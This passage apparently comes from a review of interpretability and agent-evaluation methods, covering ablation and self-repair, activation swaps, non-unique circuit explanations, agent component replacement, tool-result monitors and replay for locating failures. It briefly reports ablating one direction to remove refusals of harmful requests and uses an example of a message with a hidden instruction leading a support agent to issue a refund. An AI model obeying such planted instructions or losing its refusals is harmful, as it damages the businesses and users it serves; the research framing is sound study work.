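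To test the shape, they fitted each line to the results at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then ran the experiment at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in the new results, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, because a component that did nothing until the core's signal fell below some level would produce a flat stretch and then a rise. It is weaker evidence for a straight line, because both new values of λ lie between values already measured and a slightly curved line predicted the results better.

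The rule holds only for doses between −1 and 1, the range that ordinary inputs produce. When the researchers pushed the core past its value on the partner statement, most responses levelled off, and only ten of the 68 components stayed on their lines. The evidence also comes from a single task with a one-word answer.

A further test used a task and a set of heads that other researchers had chosen. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, the disturbance could reach ten of the known heads, and seven followed the rule. All seven were counterweights, including five backup name movers. The strongest by far was a known copy-suppression head, with a γ of −0.89, while the backups ranged from −0.02 to −0.13. Of the three heads that did not follow the rule, one had a clearly curved response. Also controlling the copy-suppression head that passed it much of the signal made its response nearly straight.

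The size of γ can be partly predicted from the weights. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. A developer could use this alignment to list likely counterweights before ablating anything, but couldn't distinguish them from relays, because the measure of alignment has no sign.

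### Where ordinary ablations fall on the scale

The dose account also changes how to read older experiments. For the neuron with activations of 10 and 8, zero ablation gives λ = −9, far beyond a complete swap and outside the range where the rule holds. Mean ablation gives a dose of zero if the average over the reference prompts is 9. If the average is 12, because the neuron is more active on other statements, the dose is 3, and the ablation strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. In the four models, mean ablation was close to neutral on average, but for some pairs the dose reached 5.1 in magnitude.

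When resample ablation draws replacements from an equal mix of true and false statements, it is about equally likely to leave the core alone or swap it completely. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed may therefore have come from uncontrolled doses, although they drew their replacements from general text, where the dose is harder to define.

Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three counterweights they checked. This doesn't contradict the earlier estimate of 30%, because they swapped the core's signal instead of deleting it, so the running total didn't tend to shrink.

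### Dormant backups or standing counterweights

Gong and colleagues describe backup heads differently, as dormant parts that become active when the main heads fail. They prove that such a part can be impossible to find in an intact network. A perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activations, and ablating either one alone changes nothing. The two behave differently only after the main heads are removed.

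Their method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and looks for candidates whose effect grows. In GPT-2 small, it ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method they tried that used only the intact network did so 67% of the time. When they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the backups did not show up, so the response was specific to the name movers. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, the gap between the two names' scores shrank by a further 0.90, so the change in those heads was sustaining the answer.

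These results fit both a proportional response and a switch. The backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. If the ablation amounted to λ = 0, a line with an own term of 1.68 and a γ of −1.11 passes through both points, but a switch would fit them too. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups contributed more as more of the main heads were removed, which fits a proportional response but could also come from several switches with different thresholds.

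The measurements at intermediate doses favour standing counterweights for the seven GPT-2 heads and most of the components in the larger models, but they don't show that dormant backups never exist. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their account would not describe a component that has no link to the core in the intact network and becomes active only after an ablation. To rule out such components, an experimenter has to look for them with the main parts removed.

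### What an ablation measures

An ablation shows how the rest of a network responds to one particular disturbance. If a developer plans to delete the head in Rushing and Nanda's example to make a model cheaper to run, the relevant number is the loss of 0.2, which includes compensation, provided that the test used the same replacement value as the deletion. The head's direct contribution of 0.5 is more relevant to explaining how the intact model reaches its answer, and neither number corrects the other because they measure different effects.

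Compensation matters less when an ablation has a large effect. When He and colleagues removed a single direction from five models, refusals of harmful requests almost disappeared, so any compensation by the remaining components was too weak to preserve the behaviour. A small effect is harder to interpret. The ablated component may be irrelevant to the behaviour, a component that counteracted it may have reduced its own effect, another component may have taken over its role, or the value substituted for its output may still have carried the signal.

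The small effects of removing components individually also don't reliably add up to the effect of removing them together. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. In the MambaVision models, removing every block of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together. A developer who tests components one at a time, finds each dispensable and then deletes them all could lose far more performance than the tests suggested.

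## Swapping activations, and why several explanations can pass

An ablation can show that a network needs a component, but not what information the component carries. To find that out, researchers propose an algorithm that the network might be following, match one of the algorithm's intermediate values to a component, and test the match by swapping activations. They run the network on one input, the base, and replace the component's value with the value it has on another input, the source. If the match is right, the network's output should be the one the algorithm predicts for the same swap.

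### A swap, step by step

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives two inputs, A and B, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

- H₁ = 0.45A + 0.05B
- H₂ = 0.05A + 0.5B

The network answers "true" if H₁ + H₂ is more than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so all four answers are right.

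The obvious proposal is that H₁ stores A, H₂ stores B, and the network then checks that both are true. A swap tests the claim about H₁:

1. Run the network on the source, A = 1 and B = 0, and record that H₁ is 0.45.
2. Run it on the base, A = 0 and B = 1, but set H₁ to 0.45 instead of 0.05. H₂ keeps its value of 0.5.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm. It now has "true" for A from the source and "true" for B from the base, so it predicts "true".
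4. Compare the outputs. H₁ + H₂ is 0.95, so the network answers "false" and the swap fails.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. For one component and N possible inputs, it is:

accuracy = (number of base–source pairs with matching outputs) / N²

Four inputs make 16 pairs for each neuron, or 32 swaps across the two neurons. Six fail, so the accuracy is 81.25%. But a network that always answered "false" would score 75%, because the algorithm predicts "false" in 24 of the 32 swaps. This network produces "true" in only two of the eight swaps that should produce it.

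Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for one step on the output the algorithm predicts after a swap. All 32 swaps now matched. The answers to the four ordinary inputs stayed the same, so no black-box test could have detected the change. In large networks, researchers test a random sample of pairs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) warns that perfect scores are unlikely on complex tasks.

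### Why the values come from real inputs

Swapping in a value from a real input leads to a specific prediction, because that value stands for something in the proposed algorithm. An arbitrary constant may not correspond to anything in the algorithm, and it can make a component look more informative than it is.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered on ten new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the lead barely changed. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically varied by only 0.12 between questions. Later layers depended on this nearly constant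 signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried anything about a particular question. Zeroing alone could have led a researcher to conclude that the neurons stored facts about capitals.

Grant and colleagues showed that even real values can combine into unnatural states. The swap in the example left H₁ at 0.45 and H₂ at 0.5, a combination that no input produces.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

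Researchers who can set internal values have far more evidence than a black-box tester, but that evidence may still fit several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two ways.

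In the first, they looked for circuits that still gave every right answer after they deleted the rest of the network, and found 85. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations on ordinary inputs. Each circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

In the second, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate values with a swap accuracy of 100%. They found such neurons for both algorithms, which together fitted the network in 159 ways.

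The swap test is much stricter than the first method. In another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 XOR formulas within a complexity limit as candidate algorithms, and only four passed.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between algorithm and neurons. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. Language models are both larger and trained on many tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate these results to them.

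These counts somewhat overstate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat one algorithm matched to two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. But if a neuron in the second layer only relays the value of a neuron in the first, swapping either neuron's activation has the same effect, and both matches are correct.

Some of the ambiguity also comes from the choice of test. Suppose a network has two parallel pathways, each sufficient for the task. A circuit containing only the first pathway passes the deletion test, and so does one containing only the second. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that in this case, if the test also includes interventions on single components, only one explanation passes.

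### Different circuits in larger models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can look for tasks that more than one circuit can perform. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subnetworks that each complete the sentences about Mary and John with perfect accuracy but share only 4.1% of their combined structure.

Yavuz found alternative explanations within groups of 12 neurons. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz copied in the values of 12 neurons from a run on a question about the intermediate step alone. The models then preferred the intermediate step to the right answer in 28 of 32 cases, and swapping 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.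 In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the preference. This was more common when the model had been less sure of the right answer. Values from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

Different circuits may nevertheless carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) with a copying task. A model reads a list of unrelated words in which a five-word sequence appears twice, and has to supply the word that followed the sequence the first time. The researchers varied how common the words were and used an automated method to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

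In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency shared only 37% of their combined connections on average, which made them look specialised. But repeated extractions for words of the same frequency shared only 38%, so most of the variation came from the extraction itself. Connections found only in the circuits for one frequency range raised accuracy in the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as in their own. In the four larger models, copying internal states between runs with rare and common words gave the predicted output at least 94% of the time.

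A method that never detects different mechanisms would give the same result, so Makou and colleagues also trained small models either to copy from the prompt or to use a memorised table, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those models, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This is good evidence that circuits with different connections can be interchangeable for the copying task. It doesn't show what would happen if someone removed one connection from the intact model. A connection may belong to one circuit but not to another that works equally well. Makou and colleagues caution that a single extraction can't distinguish the stable connections from the replaceable ones.

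### When two explanations count as the same

If different circuits can carry out the same computation, researchers need a way to decide when two explanations are equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that they are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

Their test doesn't require anyone to know the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is 1 if there is no difference on average, and 0 if the model's own variants are always closer.

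Sun and Toneva designed six algorithms, four that sort and two that count, for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built 100 models for each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the test distinguished sorting from counting where accuracy could not. On the sentences about Mary and John, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

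The test has to start from a circuit, because the researchers need to know which components they can safely alter. If several circuits fit a model, the score may depend on which one they choose. They also can't identify the shared algorithm from a high score, so they can't predict the effect of an intervention from the score alone.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it helps people predict and control the network. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, without having to choose between them.

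The comparison works only if the explanations agree about every intervention that someone might make. Two of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues list for an XOR circuit disagree about some interventions. In both, a second-layer neuron, P, is on when the inputs are equal, and another, Q, is on unless both inputs are 1. The output is "not P" in the first explanation and "Q and not P" in the second.

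| Run | P | Q | "Not P" | "Q and not P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 0, B = 1, with Q swapped in from A = 1, B = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The explanations predict the same results on every ordinary input but different results for the swap in the last row, so running that swap would refute at least one of them.

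Explanations that pass the swap test can also predict different results for other interventions, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the underlying theory doesn't specify which interventions to test. The danger is greatest when researchers search for the component that gives the best swap accuracy, which in large models usually means searching for a combination of many neurons' activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the search allows combinations of any complexity, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm.

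*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple combinations can mislead too. It imagines adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose this neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", while a separate direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural is −1 for both, because both are singular. A researcher swaps an equal mixture of the two from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. Both values in the sentence about the man then become 0, so the verb direction has moved towards the plural. The swap has made the subject's sex seem to influence the verb, although the neuron that records it has no effect in the model.

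The same thing seems to have happened in a real model. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Sutter and colleagues looked for this carry in Llama 3.1 8B and found a two-dimensional part of its internal values where swaps worked well. For example, swapping in the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. If the model relied on this part for the carry, deleting it should have spoiled many sums, but accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could have hidden some of the damage. But they also found that one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while a different direction moved the answer up or down by ten. This suggests that the swaps had linked two unrelated directions.

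*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) answers the pragmatic view on similar grounds. It argues that passing a test supports a broader conclusion only if the test rules out explanations that would fail at the real goal. Even the certificates of He and colleagues have this limit, since each covers only one kind of intervention.

How much it matters that several explanations pass depends on what a developer plans to do. They can shift Llama's answers by ten using the swap that Sutter and colleagues found, whichever explanation is right. But to stop the model from carrying, they need to know whether it uses that part of its internal values, and the deletion experiment is much better evidence about this than any number of successful swaps.

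## Replacing components of an AI agent

Researchers need a model's weights to delete an attention head or swap an activation, but anyone who builds an AI agent can replace its larger parts without them. In an agent, a language model works through a task by choosing an action, such as a command to a tool, reading the result and choosing again. Developers surround the model with parts that make narrower decisions, such as which tools to offer, when to flag a suspicious result and when to stop. To test a new part, they usually install it, run the agent on a set of tasks and compare its score with the score it got using the old part.

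If an agent scores higher after a developer replaces one component, that is good evidence that the new version does better on the tested tasks, but weaker evidence that the new component is better than the old one. The replacement often changes something else too, and the gain may depend on components that the developer left alone. Agents also vary from run to run, so a small gain may be due to chance.

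### The rule and the response

*Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (Zhang and Chang, 2026) separates a decision rule, d, from the response it triggers, r. The response includes the information the agent then receives and the actions it can take. For example, in a monitor that checks the results of an agent's tools, d determines which results trigger a warning, and r is the warning's content.

Suppose a developer replaces both and the agent's mean score rises from 50 to 70. Testing the two mixed combinations as well gives this table:

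| | Old response | New response |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 50 | 60 |
| New rule | 52 | 70 |

The new rule adds 2 points with the old response and 10 with the new one. This could happen if the new rule catches more faults, but the old response only warns the agent to be careful, while the new response lists other tools to try.

Zhang and Chang write μ(d, r) for the mean score of a combination. With 0 for old and 1 for new, they divide the total gain by way of one of the mixed combinations:

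μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀) = [μ(d₁, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₁)] + [μ(d₀, r₁) − μ(d₀, r₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of the rule under the new response, and the second is the effect of the response under the old rule. Both effects are 10 here. Using the other mixed combination, the new rule with the old response, gives 2 for the rule and 18 for the response. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the gain came from the rule.

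A developer who has measured only the 50 and the 70 can't calculate either division of the gain, but has enough evidence to adopt both changes together. The missing scores matter if the developer later rewrites the warnings, or if another company wants to install the new rule in an agent with warnings of its own. All the scores have to come from the same tasks, model and budget. If the 60 came from easier tasks, subtracting it from 70 would not measure the rule's effect.

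The division fails when the old agent had no monitor. Without a monitor, no warning ever triggers a response, so changing the response can't change the score, and the formula assigns the whole gain to the new detection rule. To find out what a detection rule contributes, an experimenter has to compare it with another rule that issues warnings, such as one that warns equally often but at random.

Even a fixed rule and a fixed response can help one agent and harm another. A warning can rescue a run that would have failed or disrupt one that would have succeeded. If p is the share of runs that fail without warnings, then:

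change in success rate = p × (share of failures rescued) − (1 − p) × (share of successes disrupted)

Suppose warnings rescue 25% of the runs that would otherwise fail and disrupt 10% of those that would otherwise succeed. They would then raise the success rate of an agent that fails 80% of the time by 18 percentage points, but lower that of an agent that fails 20% of the time by 3. The shares of rescued and disrupted runs may also differ between agents.

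### Outcome Monitors

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, tested a monitor designed to catch faults that agents easily miss, such as a tool that returns a negative price in the expected format. The monitor checks each result against patterns from earlier runs, for example that prices are always positive. When a result breaks a pattern, the monitor attaches a receipt that identifies the problem and lists other tools the agent could use, but the agent can ignore the receipt.

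Four models each ran 80 workflows with injected faults, with and without the monitor. The monitor raised the number of completed runs from 35 of 320 (10.9%) to 90 of 320 (28.1%), a gain of 17.2 percentage points (95% interval 11.3 to 23.4). This is strong evidence that the whole package helps agents complete workflows with faults like these.

Further experiments tested what produced the gain, using 57 other workflows with two models each. In one, the agents received warnings whether or not the detector had found a fault. They completed 43 of 114 runs when the receipts included the list of tools and 30 when the receipts omitted it, about the same as with no receipts. In another, every warning had the same text, including the list, but some came when the detector raised them and others later in the run. Agents completed 33 of 114 runs with the detector's timing and 32 with the later timing.

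The list of tools therefore accounts for at least part of the benefit, and there is no sign that timing matters. But the timing experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points, so timing might still matter a good deal. The detector also chose the workflows in both conditions. Zhang and Chang point out that nobody has compared the detector with a random or simpler method of choosing workflows that issues the same number of warnings.

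The closest comparison used a simpler detector that checked only the format of results. Agents completed 25 of 80 workflows with the original detector, 21 with the simpler one and 13 with neither. The difference between the detectors could easily be due to chance, and their warnings also differed in number and in the tools they listed. A team could reasonably install the package on this evidence, but has little reason to expect that a better detector would raise the completion rate further.

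The package's 17.2 points and the list's 11.4 come from different workflows, models and warning rules, so the 5.8-point difference between them does not measure the detector's contribution.

Results from tasks that agents often complete without the monitor fit the formula for rescued and disrupted runs. On workflows with no injected faults, agents completed 74 of 114 runs with or without the monitor, because it rescued five runs and disrupted five. Across Panthi and Abdelfattah's studies, the monitor's net gain was 15 to 28 percentage points where agents without it completed at most 16% of tasks, and no more than 6.3 points where they completed most tasks.

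### What the published comparisons measure

In a search up to September 2026, Zhang and Chang found 348 studies that replaced one decision-making part of an agent. They examined 94 records from 42 of the studies in detail. Most of these records compared an old part with a new one. In 33 records, researchers ran the changed agent and measured whether it completed its tasks. In another 49, they either measured something narrower, such as whether a plan named the right tools, or relied on saved runs or simulations. The remaining 12 were diagnostic summaries with no common comparison.

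Only 14 of the 33 task comparisons had an interval or a statistical test for the difference. Nine of those favoured the new part, one favoured the old part, three were inconclusive and one showed that the new part was not worse by more than a set margin. In the other 19, researchers reported a difference without enough information to judge whether it was due to chance.

Only nine of the 33, from four studies, document that the response stayed the same when the rule changed, and only three of those also report the uncertainty of the difference. Fifteen of the 33 changed a larger package, so they can justify adopting the package but can't show which part helped.

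A part can also improve at its own job without improving the agent. One study compared a fixed list of five tools with an adaptive list, whose length depended on the request. When the right tool was on the list, the agent chose it 93.1% of the time with the adaptive list and 87.1% with the fixed one. But over all requests, the agent was slightly less accurate with the adaptive list, at 71.7% compared with 73.3%. The first two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the two lists contained the right tool for different sets of requests.

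These counts show that even in a collection assembled to study this question, comparisons rarely change the rule while documenting that the response stayed the same. They don't show how common good evidence is in the field, because Zhang and Chang chose the records for a purpose and added some to check claims in their own drafts. Zhang and Chang also used language models for much of the coding, and no second person checked the judgments on individual records. About 78% of the 348 studies are preprints or similar.

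### All combinations of five parts

Testing every combination avoids having to assume that a part has the same effect whatever surrounds it. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did this with five parts that developers commonly add to agents, each in the form of instructions in the prompt:

- **Planning:** break the task into smaller goals.
- **Tool use:** call tools from a list.
- **Memory:** keep structured notes between steps.
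- **Structured reasoning:** set out the reasoning in a given format.
- **Reflection:** assess the work after each step.

Each of the five parts can be present or absent, which makes 32 versions of the agent. Liu ran every version on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from more than one article. The F1 score measures, from 0 to 1, how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the right answer.

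Liu first ran each version with a single seed, a number that fixes an experiment's random choices. Liu then repeated 16 of the versions with ten seeds for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives some of the scores, along with those of the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family.

| Parts | 8B, one seed | 8B, ten seeds | 70B, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.369 |
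| Tool use, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.441 |
| Tool use, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.441 |
| Planning, tool use, reasoning, reflection | 0.254 | 0.170 | 0.434 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 | 0.372 |

Over ten seeds, the 8B model scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five parts. Tool use alone did better with eight of the ten seeds, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.023). Liu had noticed the difference with the first seed before running the others. Without that seed, the evidence is weaker but still significant (p = 0.046).

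Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 with one seed and by an average of 0.040 over ten seeds. It raised the 70B model's score by 0.072. A developer who had tested reflection only on the smaller model would have left it out of the larger one. But the 70B figures come from a single seed and a compressed version of the model, so the gain in the 70B model is much less certain than the loss in the 8B model.

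The table shows how misleading a result from a single seed can be. The version with planning, tool use, reasoning and reflection had the third-highest score of the 32 versions in the first run of the 8B model, but its average over ten seeds was lower than the full agent's.

The best combination also depends on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8B model answered 43% correctly with tool use, reasoning and reflection, 24% with all five parts and 22% with tool use alone. The full agent was no worse than tool use alone on these problems, though these results too come from one seed.

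### Evidence that parts add up

Liu concluded that developers can largely assess the parts one at a time, and some of the results support this. An additive model, in which each part raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount whatever else is present, explains 92% of the variance in the 8B model's 32 scores on HotpotQA. Adding a term for every pair of parts improved the fit slightly but made predictions worse for scores left out of the fit.

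That conclusion is sound for tool use. Every version with tool use scored at least 0.142, and every version without it scored below 0.1. But this one difference accounts for about 86% of the variance, so the additive model can explain 92% of it without showing much about how the other four parts interact. Fitted to the same scores, the model gives reflection a constant effect of about +0.006, although adding reflection to tool use lowered the score by 0.072. A developer who used the model to decide whether to add reflection to a tool-using agent would get the wrong answer.

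The versions without tool use also lacked the procedure for submitting a final answer, because it was part of the tool instructions. Liu acknowledges that this procedure may account for some of the large effect of tool use.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Liu's test of eight of the combinations on Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable commercial model. The model scored 0.396 with tool use alone and 0.398 with all five parts. The only noticeable change, a 5% drop when Liu added memory to three other parts, was not statistically significant. Liu suggests that better models lose less from unnecessary parts. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one seed and from tasks of at most four steps, where planning and memory have little chance to help.

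Interactions do appear with longer tasks and a newer model. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.4 agents after rounds of automatic revision to the software around the model. They split the changes in each of eight revised agents into two groups, installed each group alone in the original agent and ran every version eight times on a full set of tasks. Six of the fully revised agents completed more tasks than the original agent with either group alone. In the other two cases, installing just one of the groups worked better than installing both.

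In one agent for computer tasks, neither of two groups of changes raised the success rate without the other. The original agent completed 69.9% of tasks. It completed 69.1% with only one group, 68.0% with only the other, and 72.6% with both. In a banking agent, one group alone raised the rate from 27.4% to 34.4%, but both together raised it only to 32.6%. Success rates typically varied by 2 to 5 points between runs, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. Still, a developer who tested each group separately on the first agent would probably have rejected both.

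An average improvement can also hide failures that a change introduces. The complete banking agent's success rate was 5.2 points higher than the original's, but it failed every attempt at ten tasks that the original had solved at least once in eight attempts.

### Re-running part of a recorded run

A benchmark score covers many tasks, but a developer often wants to know what went wrong in one. With replay, the developer can investigate this by intervening on a single step. The developer restores the agent to its state at that step, changes the step, and lets the agent continue. Because a model's outputs are partly random, the same change can lead to different outcomes, so the developer repeats the experiment many times and compares how often each outcome occurs.

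*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats an agent's run as a structural causal model in which each step depends on everything before it. The software can force an action, change a tool's output, edit the agent's history or switch to a different model from a given step onwards. Its basic operation, however, returns the same agent to the same point and samples its choice again, so only the random choice can differ.

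One of Shah's examples is a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund causes the harm, but the agent made the mistake one step earlier, when it decided to refund the order.

Re-running the agent from each step seems an obvious way to find it. Suppose the agent wrongly grants the refund 40% of the time when it makes the decision afresh, and the first step does not affect that rate.

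| Step at which the agent chooses again | Wrong refunds | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 40% | −60 points |
| 2. Decide on the refund | 40% | −60 points |
| 3. Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order (step 1) appears to matter as much as the decision (step 2), because restarting from step 1 also gives the agent another chance at step 2. Any early step can look responsible for this reason. Shah addresses this by blaming the latest step at which choosing again still has a statistically clear effect. Here that is step 2, after which the outcome is fixed.

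The rule works poorly when a late step has a small effect. If the agent backed out of the refund at step 3 in 1% of runs, enough repetitions would make that effect statistically significant, and the rule would identify step 3 as the cause of the failure.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that handles this case better. It estimates the agent's chance of success if it continues from each point in a run, and attributes to each step the drop in that chance from just before the step to just after it. In the refund example, the chance of avoiding the wrong refund is 60% at the start, still 60% after step 1, and zero after step 2, so step 2 accounts for the whole drop. With the 1% chance of backing out, step 2 would account for 59 percentage points and step 3 for one.

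They applied this to a coding agent that fixes faults in real software. In 47 failed runs, they restarted the agent from many points, with an average of 331 restarts per run. They also asked four OpenAI models to read the transcripts and mark the first mistake, a method many researchers currently use to locate failures. At 107 of the 162 steps the models marked, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. The models identified the step with the largest drop in only seven of 188 answers.

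Sixteen restarts on either side of a marked step could miss a small drop, and the largest drop was identified less reliably in some runs than in others. Even so, abandoning a run and starting over where the measurements favoured it would raise expected success from 44% to 57%, while doing so where a model had marked a mistake brought no gain.

A third approach replaces a step with a corrected version. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to propose three small corrections to a step, and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. This helps repair runs, but it can blame too many steps. For example, replacing the last line of a wrong calculation with the right answer fixes the result, even if the error occurred on the first line.

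Bonagiri and colleagues report successful repairs to 555 of 1,299 failed runs. They tested outcomes by executing the program only on the programming benchmark, which produced 201 of the repairs. For the 354 repairs on the other benchmarks, they relied on a model's predictions of what would have happened, which may be right but aren't experiments on the agent.

### Dividing credit between steps

Testing steps one at a time also overstates their combined effect when a failure needs two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, each independently goes wrong 30% of the time, and both went wrong in the recorded run. If the agent repeats only step 1 and step 2 stays as recorded, the chance of failure falls by 70 points, from 100% to 30%. Repeating only step 2 has the same effect. The two effects add up to 140 points, but repeating both steps lowers the chance of failure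 by only 91 points, to 9%.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the 91 points without counting any of them twice. It considers every order in which one could fix the steps as recorded, notes how much each step adds to the chance of failure at its turn, and averages:

1. With neither step fixed, the chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
2. Fixing one step as recorded raises it to 0.30, which adds 0.21.
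3. Fixing the other raises it to 1, which adds 0.70.
4. Each step comes first in one order and second in the other, so each receives (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455.

The shares sum to 0.91, as they should. A run of 20 steps has more than a million possible sets of steps, so Shah's software samples orderings of the steps at random and stops when it reaches a spending limit.

The same method divides the gain from 50 to 70 in the first example. It assigns 6 points to the rule, the average of 2 and 10, and 14 points to the response, the average of 10 and 18. But no experiment on that agent would show a 6-point effect from replacing the rule. A Shapley value averages a component's effect over different combinations of the other components, while a developer planning a particular replacement needs the effect in the combination the agent will actually use.

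In Liu's results for the 8B model on HotpotQA, reflection has a Shapley value of +0.004, so adding it changes the score very little on average. But adding it to an agent whose only other component is tool use lowers the score by 0.072. A developer choosing between those two versions would need to know about this drop, which the Shapley value doesn't show.

### How researchers checked replay

Nobody knows in advance which step caused a real agent to fail, so researchers test replay methods on artificial runs where they chose which steps determine the outcome. Shah built a run of three steps in which only the second affected the outcome, and the method identified it. In another run, the outcome depended on two steps jointly, as in the calculation above. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third, close to the correct values of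 0.455, 0.455 and zero.

These tests show that the calculations work when the assumptions hold, but not that a tester can restore a real agent's situation accurately. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools that always behave the same way, whereas a developer testing a real agent can't send the same email or charge the same customer 300 times.

Shen and colleagues tested their estimator on 2,000 artificial runs. They then checked the restoration by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software environment and comparing every result with the original. They could reproduce 70 of 94 runs and discarded the other 24, in which programs printed values that changed unpredictably. Excluding them avoids false comparisons, but the conclusions may not hold for such runs.

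*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) shows why a replay also needs a control in which nothing changes. Gonuguntla interrupted coding agents partway through a task and continued each run with either a different model or, as a control, the same one. Both models were set to always choose the most likely next word, which should have removed the randomness. Even so, one model departed from its earlier run in more than 90% of the controls, and the other in about half. A single replay that ends differently therefore doesn't show that the altered step mattered.

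Changing the model still had a clear effect compared with these controls. When the change came early in the run, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one about three-quarters of the time. When the same model continued, its first action differed in 35% of cases for one model and 6% for the other.

### What production logs leave out

Companies already hold records of thousands of ordinary runs, and comparing those is much cheaper than running experiments. But the comparisons can mislead, because the system didn't assign components to tasks at random. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, a component that sends each request to one of several models. Sending harder requests to the larger model can make it look worse in the logs.

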